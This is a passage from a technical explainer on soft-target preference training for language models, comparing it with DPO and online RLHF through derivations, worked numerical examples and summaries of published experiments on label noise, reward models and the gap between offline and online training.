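The second term uses `logsigmoid(-m)` because 1 − σ(m) = σ(−m), and this form avoids taking the logarithm of a number that has rounded to zero. The reference model's log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once and store them with the scores. To check the setup, a developer can look at the average loss on the first batch, which should be 0.693. Any other value means that the policy and the reference model don't start identical, or that dropout is making them differ.

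In their offline experiments, Sun and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, using the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 256 prompts per step. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and kept the one with the highest average reward on validation prompts, which was not necessarily the one with the lowest loss.

### Which policy minimises the loss?

The condition m = Δr/τ concerns one pair. If it holds for every pair of possible responses to a prompt, it determines the whole policy. To see this, pick any response y₀ as a fixed point of comparison. For every other response y,

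log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − log(π(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) = (r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)) / (τβ).

Moving everything that involves y₀ to the right-hand side gives

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y)/(τβ) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for all responses to the prompt. Exponentiating, and choosing c(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/(τβ)) / Z(x).

This is the solution of the RLHF objective from the first section, with τβ in place of β. Under the right conditions, then, supervised training on soft targets has the same optimum as reinforcement learning that maximises

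E(r(x, y)) − τβ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Fisch and colleagues prove the equivalence for their squared-error loss. Their proof also applies to cross-entropy because both losses are lowest when the margin equals the scaled score gap for every pair. They note that the reward function doesn't have to come from a Bradley-Terry model and that the reward model can be much larger than the policy. The result also holds for a bad reward function, so the optimal policy reproduces that function's errors.

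This describes the ideal minimum, but not how much data it takes to get near it. In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues address that question for three related objectives, including one they call preference distillation. They model preference data as evidence about a target language model and prove that the learned model converges to that target at a rate of 1/n.

### Trading τ against β

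The optimal policy depends on the temperature τ and on β only through their product, τβ. Halving τ therefore has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so sharpening the targets acts like weakening the KL constraint. With β = 0.1, lowering τ from 1 to 0.25 gives the same optimum as RLHF with a KL coefficient of 0.025.

In the two-response example from the first section, the optimal probability of the first response was 0.65 at β = 0.5, which corresponds to τ = 1 here. It is also 0.65 at τ = 0.5 and β = 1. Ji and colleagues prove more generally that any two settings with the same product βτ share an optimum if the model has unlimited capacity.

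Settings with the same product βτ have the same optimum, but training approaches it differently because τ changes the target q, while β changes how quickly p responds to the policy. The next table shows the full factor β(q − p) for the example pair, which has a score gap of 0.8, under two settings with βτ = 0.05. The optimal log-ratio gap is 16 nats in both.

| Log-ratio gap reached | τ = 1, β = 0.05 | τ = 0.1, β = 0.5 |
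|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.0095 | 0.2498 |
| 8 nats | 0.0046 | 0.0088 |
| 12 nats | 0.0022 | 0.0011 |
| 16 nats | 0 | 0 |

The sharper setting starts with a gradient 26 times as strong as the softer one's, but by 12 nats its gradient is only half as strong. It makes fast progress at first and then slows down, because p is already above 0.99 and can barely increase further.

Adam rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradients, so the overall strength of the pull matters less than how it is divided among the pairs. The temperature also changes this division. At τ = 1, a pair with a score gap of 3.0 starts with 18 times the pull of a pair with a gap of 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the ratio is only about 2. Softer targets therefore concentrate early training on the pairs that the reward model separates clearly, while sharper targets give near-ties much more influence.

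Settings with the same product can produce different policies because training usually ends long before the differences in their training paths disappear. Ji and colleagues saw this with their EXO loss when they held the product at 0.05. Their reward model scored the policy's responses above the dataset's chosen ones 88.4% of the time at τ = 1, 88.0% at τ = 0.5, 87.2% at τ = 0.1 and 84.8% at τ = 0.05.

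A developer who lowers τ but wants to keep the same optimum should raise β by the same factor. Lowering τ alone sharpens the targets and also moves the optimal policy further from the reference model.

### What the equivalence depends on

The derivation depends on the loss constraining every response, but a real dataset contains only a handful of responses per prompt, and the loss doesn't constrain the others. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The only training pair contains the first two, and its optimal log-ratio gap is 1.1 nats, so the first should be three times as probable as the second. Policies with probabilities of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) all match this target. The last policy produces the third response 96% of the time, even though the reward model may never have scored it.

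*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that this can happen with IPO, another offline loss with a finite target margin. A policy can minimise the IPO loss while giving probability to a response that the reference model never produces, which makes its KL divergence from the reference model unbounded. An ordinary language model gives every text some probability, so in practice the divergence would be finite but could be very large. A finite margin limits how far training separates the two responses in a pair, but it doesn't keep the policy as a whole near the reference model.

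Fisch and colleagues guarantee coverage by assuming that every pair of responses can appear in the data. A weaker assumption is enough, namely that a chain of pairs connects every response to every other. This works because score gaps add up, so a policy that matches the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C also matches the gap between A and C. But even the weaker assumption can't be met when the responses are all the texts a model could write, so offline training has to rely on the network to generalise from the pairs it has.

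The second requirement is that the policy can represent the optimum. Ji and colleagues cite a theoretical result that models that generate one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of the form π_ref · exp(r/β). Intuitively, a reward model scores a finished text, whereas the policy has to choose each token before generating the rest.

When the policy can't match every target, the minimum is a compromise that depends on details irrelevant to the ideal solution. Pairs that appear more often get more weight, as do pairs with targets near 0.5, because a small error in the margin raises the loss by roughly q(1 − q)/2 times the error squared. The same small error raises the loss over five times as much at q = 0.690 as at q = 0.961. The values of τ and β then affect which errors the policy makes, so their product alone no longer determines the result, even after unlimited training.

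The optimiser also has to reach the minimum. The loss has a single minimum as a function of m, but m is a complicated function of the network's weights, so the loss is not guaranteed to have a single minimum as a function of the weights. One pass over the data at a small learning rate may leave many pairs well short of their optimal margins, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model than one would expect from τβ alone.

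The scores have to be finite and repeatable. An infinite gap between two scores gives q = 1, a hard label, and makes the optimal margin infinite. Fisch and colleagues observe that β can slow the approach to this degenerate solution but cannot prevent it. The reference model must also give every response a non-zero probability, because no finite reward can raise a probability that starts at zero.

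If scores vary from one run to the next, the policy can learn too small a margin. Suppose the measured gap is 2.8 half the time and −1.2 the other half, for an average of 0.8. At τ = 1, the two targets are 0.943 and 0.231. A policy trained on both learns their average, 0.587, which corresponds to a margin of 0.35 instead of 0.8. Averaging the scores before applying the sigmoid avoids this.

Finally, the targets have to come from a single score per response, with no other term in the loss. A model that compares two responses directly might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no policy can match all three preferences. Blending in hard labels also moves the optimum. In Zhang and colleagues' loss, the effective target for the labelled winner is α + (1 − α)q, where α is the weight on the hard label. With α = 0.5 and q = 0.690, the effective target is 0.845 and the optimal margin is 1.70, more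 than double the 0.8 that the reward model alone implies.

### Forward or backward KL?

Papers use different names for this loss. Minimising the cross-entropy is the same as minimising KL(q ‖ p), with the target first and the policy second. Sun and colleagues call this the "backward" Bernoulli KL divergence (a Bernoulli distribution has two outcomes), and in an appendix they also call it "reverse". Ji and colleagues call the many-response form "forward" KL, although the order of the arguments is the same. An appendix to the paper by Sun and colleagues also prints the same formula under "forward" as under "backward", apparently by mistake.

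The many-response form uses K responses to one prompt. A softmax, which generalises the sigmoid to more than two options, turns the scores r/τ into target probabilities q₁, …, q_K. A second softmax turns the policy's log-ratios, multiplied by β, into probabilities p₁, …, p_K. The loss is the cross-entropy between q and p, and its negative gradient with respect to each response's log-probability is β(q_k − p_k).

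Ji and colleagues prove that if the responses come from the reference model and K grows without limit, the gradient of this loss approaches the gradient of a divergence between distributions over whole responses. At β = 1, that divergence is KL(π* ‖ π), where π* is the optimal policy. RLHF minimises the same divergence with the arguments swapped, KL(π ‖ π*), which Ji and colleagues call reverse KL. Their "reverse" loss is therefore different from the "backward" loss of Sun and colleagues, despite the similar names.

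If the policy can represent π*, minimising either KL(π* ‖ π) or KL(π ‖ π*) leads to it. Otherwise, the two lead to different policies. KL(π* ‖ π) becomes very large when the policy gives almost no probability to responses that are likely under π*. If a prompt has two good kinds of answer and the policy can't produce both without also producing poorer answers in between, minimising this divergence spreads probability across all of them. KL(π ‖ π*) mostly penalises the policy for writing responses that are unlikely under π*, so minimising it can lead to a policy that produces only one of the good kinds.

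Ji and colleagues report some evidence of this spreading in their film-review experiment. They compared how much reward each method gained for a given divergence from the starting model. The soft-target loss did better with four responses per prompt than DPO did with hard-labelled pairs, but worse with eight responses than with four. They attribute the decline to the direction of the KL divergence, since their own loss, which uses the other direction, did not get worse with eight. The result for large K applies only loosely, if at all, when there are two responses per prompt. Each pair then involves a single probability, which the policy can usually match when fitting that pair alone, so any compromise has to come from fitting many pairs at once.

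## How does this differ from training on hard preference labels?

DPO fixes q at 1 for the labelled winner, so its optimal margin is infinite, whereas a soft target has a finite optimum at m = Δr/τ. With hard labels, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5. No training run reaches an infinite margin, but the hard-label loss keeps pushing the margin up.

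### What minimises the DPO loss?

Fisch and colleagues analyse this in a simple case where the dataset has no prompts, each response appears in only one pair, and the policy has a separate parameter for every response. The margins can then vary independently, and each pair's loss approaches zero only as its margin goes to infinity. They prove that every policy that minimises the DPO loss has infinite margins, whatever the value of β.

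An infinite margin means that the winner is infinitely more probable than the loser. Since no probability can exceed 1, the loser's must be zero, while the winner's only has to be above zero. A policy therefore minimises the loss whenever it assigns zero probability to every losing response and some probability to every winner. It can assign the remaining probability to responses that were never in the dataset.

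Suppose A beats B, C beats D, and a fifth response E appears in no pair. A policy with probabilities (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0) has a DPO loss of zero, but so does one with (0.001, 0, 0.001, 0, 0.998), which almost never produces a preferred response.

With soft targets, the losers B and D would keep some probability. But E could still take nearly all the probability, like the third response in the earlier example, because no pair constrains it.

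The corollary shows only that bad solutions exist. Fisch and colleagues also show that gradient descent can lead to one, using a model that picks each word independently of the others. For example, suppose the vocabulary is "the", "film", "was", "good" and "bad", all equally likely at first. The winner is "the film was good" and the loser is "the film was bad". Training raises the parameter for "good", lowers the one for "bad" and leaves the other three unchanged. But the five probabilities must sum to 1, so "the", "film" and "was" become less likely as "good" becomes more likely.

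When the log-ratio gap reaches 6 nats, the winner's probability has fallen from 0.0016 to 0.00007, while that of "good good good good" has risen from 0.0016 to 0.57. In this model, the winner's probability falls fastest when the two responses are nearly alike. A soft target would eventually stop the process, but at β = 0.1 a gap of 6 nats is a margin of only 0.6, so soft targets can also lower the probabilities of both responses.

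### Do the assumptions hold for real models?

The assumption of separate pairs is often close to true. Fisch and colleagues point out that practical datasets usually have one label per pair, or at most a few. But if ten people judge the same pair and seven prefer the first response, the average DPO loss is exactly the cross-entropy with q = 0.7, and the optimal margin is ln(7/3), or 0.85. So hard labels produce infinite margins only when all the labels for a pair agree, which is more likely when there are few of them.

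Real policies don't have a separate parameter for each response, but they have far more parameters than there are training pairs. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this is enough for a policy to memorise labels that contain no pattern. They replaced the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset with coin flips and trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, on them with DPO. The training loss fell almost to zero after three passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Their main experiments on the same dataset used one pass at 10⁻⁶.

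The assumption that training continues to the optimum fails most clearly. For this reason, Im and Li analyse a limited number of training steps in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* A policy that starts as a competent language model and takes one pass through the data in small steps is unlikely to end up writing only "good". But the probability of good responses does fall in practice, as NVIDIA found in its DPO run for Nemotron-4.

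### Near ties and clear wins

DPO treats a narrow win and an overwhelming one identically. The table compares the two at τ = 1 and β = 0.1:

| Pair and target | q | Initial pull | Optimal m | Optimal log-ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie (Δr = 0.1), soft | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 1 nat |
| Clear win (Δr = 3.0), soft | 0.953 | 0.453 | 3.0 | 30 nats |
| Either pair, hard | 1 | 0.500 | infinite | infinite |

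If the soft targets are calibrated, a labeller would choose the lower-scored response in 47.5% of such near ties but only 4.7% of such clear wins. A hard label on a near tie therefore pushes the policy strongly in an almost random direction. These pushes mostly cancel across many similar pairs, but with only a few, the policy may learn to favour some incidental difference between the responses.

Near ties are common. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 17% of the pairs examined in UltraFeedback had equal scores. The version that Kim and colleagues used had 6%, so the share depends on how developers build the pairs. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two harms from ignoring the scores. The policy unlearns good responses that lost narrowly,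 and it learns to favour poor responses that beat something worse. Soft targets reduce the first harm but don't remove the second, because a poor response that clearly beats a terrible one still gets a target near 1.

Nath and colleagues instead object that DPO learns equal rewards for two responses when people are evenly split between them. They see this as a failure to tell the responses apart. But equal rewards are correct if the goal is calibration, and a soft target of 0.5 is meant to produce them.

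### Five targets for the same pair

Hard labels can be wrong as well as overconfident. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the noise in preference data at 20 to 40%, whether people or language models labelled it. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) counts both incorrect and ambiguous labels as noise. Ideally, training would reverse an incorrect label and replace an ambiguous one with a target near 0.5.

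Suppose a labeller chose a response that the reward model scores 0.8 points below the alternative. Here are five possible targets for the chosen response:

| Target | Value | Optimal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human hard label (DPO) | 1 | +∞ |
| Reward model's hard verdict | 0 | −∞ |
| Constant smoothing (cDPO), 10% noise | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Noise correction (rDPO), 10% noise | 1.125 | +∞ |
| Soft target, τ = 1 | 0.310 | −0.8 |

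A hard label from the reward model records which response scored higher, but not by how much. This makes the label very sensitive to small scoring errors near a tie. If an error changes the gap from 0.1 to −0.1, the hard label flips from 1 to 0, while the soft target at τ = 1 moves only from 0.525 to 0.475.

Eric Mitchell's cDPO assumes that each label is wrong with a fixed probability ε and sets every target to 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the optimal margin for every pair is ln 9, about 2.2. This makes the optimum finite, but it is the same for near ties and clear wins. A soft target at τ = 1 would match cDPO's target only when the score gap is about 2.2.

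The rDPO method of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tries to recover the loss that correct labels would have given. Its loss for one pair is

[−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

If labels flip at random with probability ε, the average of this loss is the DPO loss on the unflipped labels. At ε = 0.1, it is cross-entropy with a target of 1.125, which no probability can match. For a pair with one label, the pull never drops below 0.125, so the optimal margin is again infinite. The correction also amplifies the randomness of individual labels. At ε = 0.45, the two log terms have weights of 5.5 and 4.5, so each label has a large effect that only a large dataset can average out.

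Both methods use one noise rate for the whole dataset, so they can't identify which labels are doubtful. A soft target can vary from pair to pair, although its quality depends on the reward model's scores.

### More information or less noise?

Soft targets could improve on human hard labels partly because a pretrained reward model can bring in information from comparisons outside the policy's dataset. Part of this benefit would remain even if a developer converted the soft targets into hard labels.

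A reward model trained on the same pairs as the policy provides no additional preference data. Zhang and colleagues cite the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that passing data through a model cannot increase the information the data contains. A reward model built on a different or larger language model could still add knowledge from that model's own training. Even without new information, a reward model can make the existing information easier to learn from by pooling evidence from similar pairs and replacing each label with an estimated probability.

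To see why that might help, suppose the running example's target of 0.690 is exactly the probability that a labeller prefers the first response. At the start of training, the soft target gives a pull of 0.19 towards that response. A hard label gives a pull of 0.5, towards that response 69% of the time and away from it 31% of the time. The average is also 0.19, but the standard deviation is 0.46. Reducing the standard error of that average to 0.05 would take about 86 independent labels for this pair.

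Zhang and colleagues prove a related lemma about the loss itself. The DPO loss varies across datasets for two reasons: the pairs differ, and the label for a given pair could have gone either way. Call the true preference probability p*. Switching the label changes a pair's loss by the size of the margin m, so the randomness of the label contributes a variance of

p*(1 − p*) · m².

Using p* as the target removes this term without changing the average loss, so the variance is never higher than DPO's. It is strictly lower unless, for every pair, either all people agree or the policy has a margin of zero. The lemma assumes perfect targets, but a real reward model has errors.

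### Mixing the two kinds of label

Zhang and colleagues hedge against those errors with their mixed target. For the labeller's choice it is (1 − α)q + α, where α is the weight on the hard label. The mixture matters most when the reward model and the labeller disagree. Take the pair from the previous table, where the labeller chose a response with q = 0.310:

| α | Mixed target | Optimal margin |
|---|---|---|
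| 0 | 0.310 | −0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.448 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.655 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.862 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 1 | +∞ |

At α = 0.2, the policy still learns to prefer the reward model's choice, but only slightly. At about α = 0.28, the target is 0.5, which favours neither response. With α = 0.5 or more, the target favours the labeller's choice however confident the reward model is. For example, if the reward model scored the chosen response 3 points lower than the rejected one, q would be 0.047 and the mixed target at α = 0.5 would be 0.524.

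Mixing brings back some of the label noise. If q equals p*, the contribution of label noise to the variance is α² times what it is in DPO, so at α = 0.5 a quarter of it remains. (Zhang and colleagues' written proof covers only α = 0, but the same decomposition gives this result.)

When q is not equal to p*, there is also a bias. Zhang and colleagues bound a policy's expected loss under the true preferences by the sum of three terms:

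1. its average loss on the training pairs, using the mixed targets;
2. a term of order √(V · log(|Π|/δ) / n) + log|Π| / n, where V is the observed variance of the loss, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of pairs and δ is the probability that the bound fails;
3. a term proportional to (1 − α) times the average error in the reward model's probabilities.

Lowering α tends to reduce V but increases the third term. A larger dataset shrinks the second term but not the third, because more preference pairs can't correct a reward model's consistent errors.

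As a rough calculation, suppose that p* is 0.69 for n similar pairs and that the reward model's targets are all too high by 0.1. The mean squared error of the average mixed target is then lowest at α = 0.04 for a single pair, 0.48 for 20 pairs and 0.82 for 100. Soft targets therefore help most when the policy has few comparable pairs to learn from. With many pairs, the noise in the labels averages out, and a biased reward model adds more error than it removes.

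The bound doesn't prove that soft targets beat hard ones, and Zhang and colleagues call the gain "problem-dependent rather than universal". The bound is also loose. If the policy's preference probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99, an error of 0.1 in every target can add as much as 0.65 to the bound at α = 0, close to the entire loss at the start of training. The analysis treats the reward model as fixed in advance, but in their own method the reward model and the policy learn from the same labels. The assumption of a fixed reward model fits a pretrained one better.

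### Why might a separate reward model judge better?

Training a separate reward model on the same pairs is only useful if it ranks responses more accurately than the policy's implicit margin does. Rafailov and colleagues left open how the two compare on unfamiliar data.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data, using language models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The two kinds were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. The implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

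Using the better judge also produced a better policy. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new responses, a judge ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the rankings. The starting policy had a win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. This rose to 13.9% with the explicit model as judge, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

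One proposed explanation is that a policy has to learn to write good answers, while a reward model only has to recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%. It could not generate a single correct route, so a model can evidently learn to judge answers well without learning to write them.

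Razin and colleagues argue instead that the implicit model depends too much on exact wording. An explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which largely reflects meaning, so raising the score of one response tends to raise the scores of its paraphrases. The implicit margin is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens. If the winner starts with "Yes" and a paraphrase starts with "Sure", raising the probability of "Yes" as the first word can lower the probability of "Sure".

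They demonstrated this by training models to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. Both the explicit and the implicit models were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

With ordinary preference data, the differences were smaller and did not always favour the explicit model. These are average accuracies over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

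| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
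| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found explicit models better on unfamiliar data. But they mostly tested shifts between collections of chat, question answering and summaries, whereas Razin and colleagues tested a shift from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain why the implicit model did better on that shift.

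Another reason, Zhang and colleagues suggest, is that explicit models are less prone to memorising noise. In their coin-flip experiment, the explicit model's training loss stayed near the level of random guessing while DPO's fell almost to zero. They attribute this to the size of the output layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in the explicit model and 103 million in the policy. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the rest of each model has the same design and over a billion parameters, which should be enough to memorise the labels with either output layer.

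Soft targets give the policy the reward model's scores on the training pairs, but not the reward model's ability to generalise beyond them. The policy still learns by changing token probabilities, so it may mishandle a paraphrase that the reward model would have scored correctly. Adding paraphrased responses to the training pairs could transfer more of what the reward model has learned, since it can score them without new human labels.

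## How does this differ from online RLHF?

In online RLHF, the policy generates new responses throughout training and the reward model scores each one. Soft-target training uses the same kind of reward model, but only on a fixed set of responses. The earlier derivation showed that both methods can have the same optimal policy when the data cover every response. In practice they train on different text, and online training gives the better policy in most published comparisons.

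### One training step of each

An online step has four parts:

1. The current policy writes K responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores every response.
3. The training code estimates each response's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's typical response to that prompt.
4. An update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, while a KL penalty holds the policy near the reference model.

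The next step begins with new responses from the updated policy.

Online algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. RLOO compares each score with the average of the others, so scores of 2.0, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give advantages of 1.33, 0.27, −0.67 and −0.93. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of all four scores and divides by their standard deviation, which gives 1.50, 0.30, −0.75 and −1.05. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from a partial response, so that every token gets its own advantage.

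An offline step reads a stored pair and its target q, computes the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses, and moves the margin m towards Δr/τ, all without sampling or scoring.

For a given pair, though, the two updates are very similar. Suppose RLOO uses two responses per prompt and subtracts the KL penalty from each score, so that a response is worth r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The two advantages are then Δr − m and −(Δr − m), and the update direction is

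½(Δr − m) · (∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x)).

The soft-target update is β(q − p) times the same bracket. At τ = 1, both factors are positive when m is below Δr, negative when it is above, and zero when they are equal. Given the same pair, both methods therefore push the margin m in the same direction and stop when it reaches Δr. The important difference is where the pair comes from.

### Computing costs

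| | Offline soft targets | Online RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the responses | People or any models, before training | The current policy, at every step |
| When the reward model runs | Once per response, before training | On every new response |
| Networks in memory during training | The policy, plus the reference model unless its log-probabilities are stored | The policy, reference model and reward model, often a second copy of the policy for fast generation, and a critic for PPO |
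| What can run in parallel | All the scoring | Responses within a step, but each step waits for the previous update |

The extra networks in online RLHF take up memory. With the Adam optimiser and mixed-precision arithmetic, a network in training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter and a frozen one about 2. If every network has 8 billion parameters, offline training with stored reference log-probabilities needs about 128 GB, not counting the intermediate results of each calculation. RLOO or GRPO needs about 176 GB, and PPO needs about 304 GB because it also trains a critic.

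Generation also takes time. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs and used at least 8 more just to generate responses. Their instruction-following runs lasted 1,500 steps and went through 1,000 prompts about 47 times. With eight responses each time a prompt was used, such a run would require generating and scoring about 375,000 responses. Offline training with one pair of responses for each of the 1,000 prompts would require only 2,000 scores.

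Soft-target training combines static preference pairs with a separate reward model, so it doesn't fit the usual advice on choosing a method. NVIDIA's *Choose an RL Alignment Step* recommends DPO for developers who have only static preference pairs, and RLHF for those with a separate reward model or judge.

### When the best response is missing

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0 and 3. The dataset contains only A and B, so the reward model never scores C. The table shows what happens with β = τ = 1 if the policy has a separate parameter for each response:

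| Response | Reward | Reference model | After offline training | RLHF optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| B | 0 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| C (not in the data) | 3 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Average reward | | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.97 |

Offline training fits its only target perfectly, making A 2.7 times as probable as B. It doesn't change C's parameter, but C becomes slightly less likely because the three probabilities have to sum to 1. A real network might raise C's probability if C resembles A, but the loss doesn't measure whether it does.

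An online policy that samples eight responses to this prompt has a 57% chance of producing C at least once. If it does, the reward model gives C the highest score, and the update makes C more likely in the next batch.

This only works if the policy sometimes writes C. If C's probability were 1 in 100,000, the policy would need about 100,000 attempts on average to produce it once. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference methods remain limited by what the policy produces. Offline data has an advantage here because a person or a stronger model can write a response that the policy would almost never produce itself.

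### Iterative and online DPO

DPO can also train on responses generated during training. In online DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The DPO loss then trains the policy to prefer the highest-scoring response over the lowest-scoring one, and the updated policy generates new responses for the next step. Online DPO needs a reward model throughout training, but no critic.

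Iterative DPO does the same in longer rounds, generating new responses only at the start of each. Zhang and colleagues found that it consistently beat offline DPO, but generating and labelling new responses in every round was costly, so they developed an offline alternative, DP3O.

Lanchantin and colleagues place all these versions on one scale by s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Online DPO has s = 1, while offline DPO has s = ∞ because the generating model never changes. They call anything in between semi-online training. With s = 10, for example, the responses for ten steps can be generated in parallel.

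All of these versions use hard labels, but a reward model can just as easily compute soft targets for fresh responses. Whether the data are offline and whether the targets are soft are separate choices:

| | Hard labels | Soft targets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | DPO | Offline RPO |
| Fresh responses | Iterative and online DPO | Online RPO |

If each round's policy becomes the reference model for the next and the rewards stay the same, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response after many rounds, as Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. With τ = 1, a first round that reaches its optimum produces a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), and a second produces one proportional to π_ref · exp(2r/β).

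Three such rounds have the same optimum as one round with β divided by three. NVIDIA's three rounds of RPO for Nemotron-4 moved the reference model in this way, although each round may have stopped well short of its optimum. Kim, Yun and colleagues suggest keeping the original reference model, or subtracting the margin the policy has already reached from the score gap. If the gap is 0.8 and the policy has reached a margin of 0.5, the next round's target is a further 0.3.

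### How large is the gap?

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human judgement and used it to relabel four public datasets. They trained the offline policies directly on these labels. For the online policies, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same labels, then used it to judge the responses that the policy generated during training. They used the IPO loss for both the offline and online policies.

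At a given KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline policies, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The comparison accounts for KL divergence but not for the extra compute that online training needs.

Lanchantin and colleagues found a large gap with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automatic checker marked the answers in their mathematics runs, and a pretrained reward model scored the responses in their instruction-following runs. These are accuracies on Math500 and scores from a GPT-4o judge on two tests of instruction following:

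| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well, which suggests that fresh responses mattered more than the choice of loss. Semi-online training captured most of the benefit, except on ArenaHard, where s = 10 closed less than half of the gap with GPT-4o as the judge. With an older GPT-4 judge, s = 10 and fully online DPO scored almost the same on that benchmark.

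Not every study finds online training better. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on two preference datasets. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, responses from offline DPO beat those of the starting model 84.3% of the time, compared with 81.7% for online DPO, 81.6% for GRPO and 80.9% for PPO. On UltraFeedback, offline and online DPO both won about 69% of the time, while GRPO won 74.2%.

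The source of the labels may explain much of this disagreement. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the offline methods learned from the datasets' own labels, while the online methods learned from a reward model's judgements. The online methods therefore had fresher responses but less reliable labels. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs, the same reward model judged the responses for both offline and online methods, so only the freshness of the responses differed.

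Offline training can even outperform online training when the judge is weak. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports scores of 61.3 for offline training and 55.1 for online training on Anthropic's data, with a small model as the judge in both. According to the paper, online training scored lower because the policy's new responses differed from those the judge was trained on, and the judge was never updated.

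### Why might fresh responses help?

One explanation is coverage, which is how well the training responses represent those the optimal policy would generate. A simple measure is the largest value of π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all responses, where π* is the optimal policy and μ is the distribution of the training responses. In the three-response example, the maximum is 5.5 if the training responses are sampled from the reference model and infinite if C never appears.

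Kim, Yun and colleagues use a related measure, C, to show how online training can improve its own coverage. They prove that, in the worst case, an offline method that samples only from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² pairs to bring the policy's parameters within a distance ε of the optimum. Online DPO needs on the order of

max(R²/ε², C · log(R/ε)),

where R limits how far the optimum can be from the starting policy. With C = 1,000, R = 3.5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, this is about 3,600 pairs instead of 100,000. Both methods need roughly C pairs before they learn much. After that, the online policy writes responses closer to the optimal ones, so each new batch is more informative. The proof assumes a simple class of policies and a judge whose labels follow the true preference probabilities.

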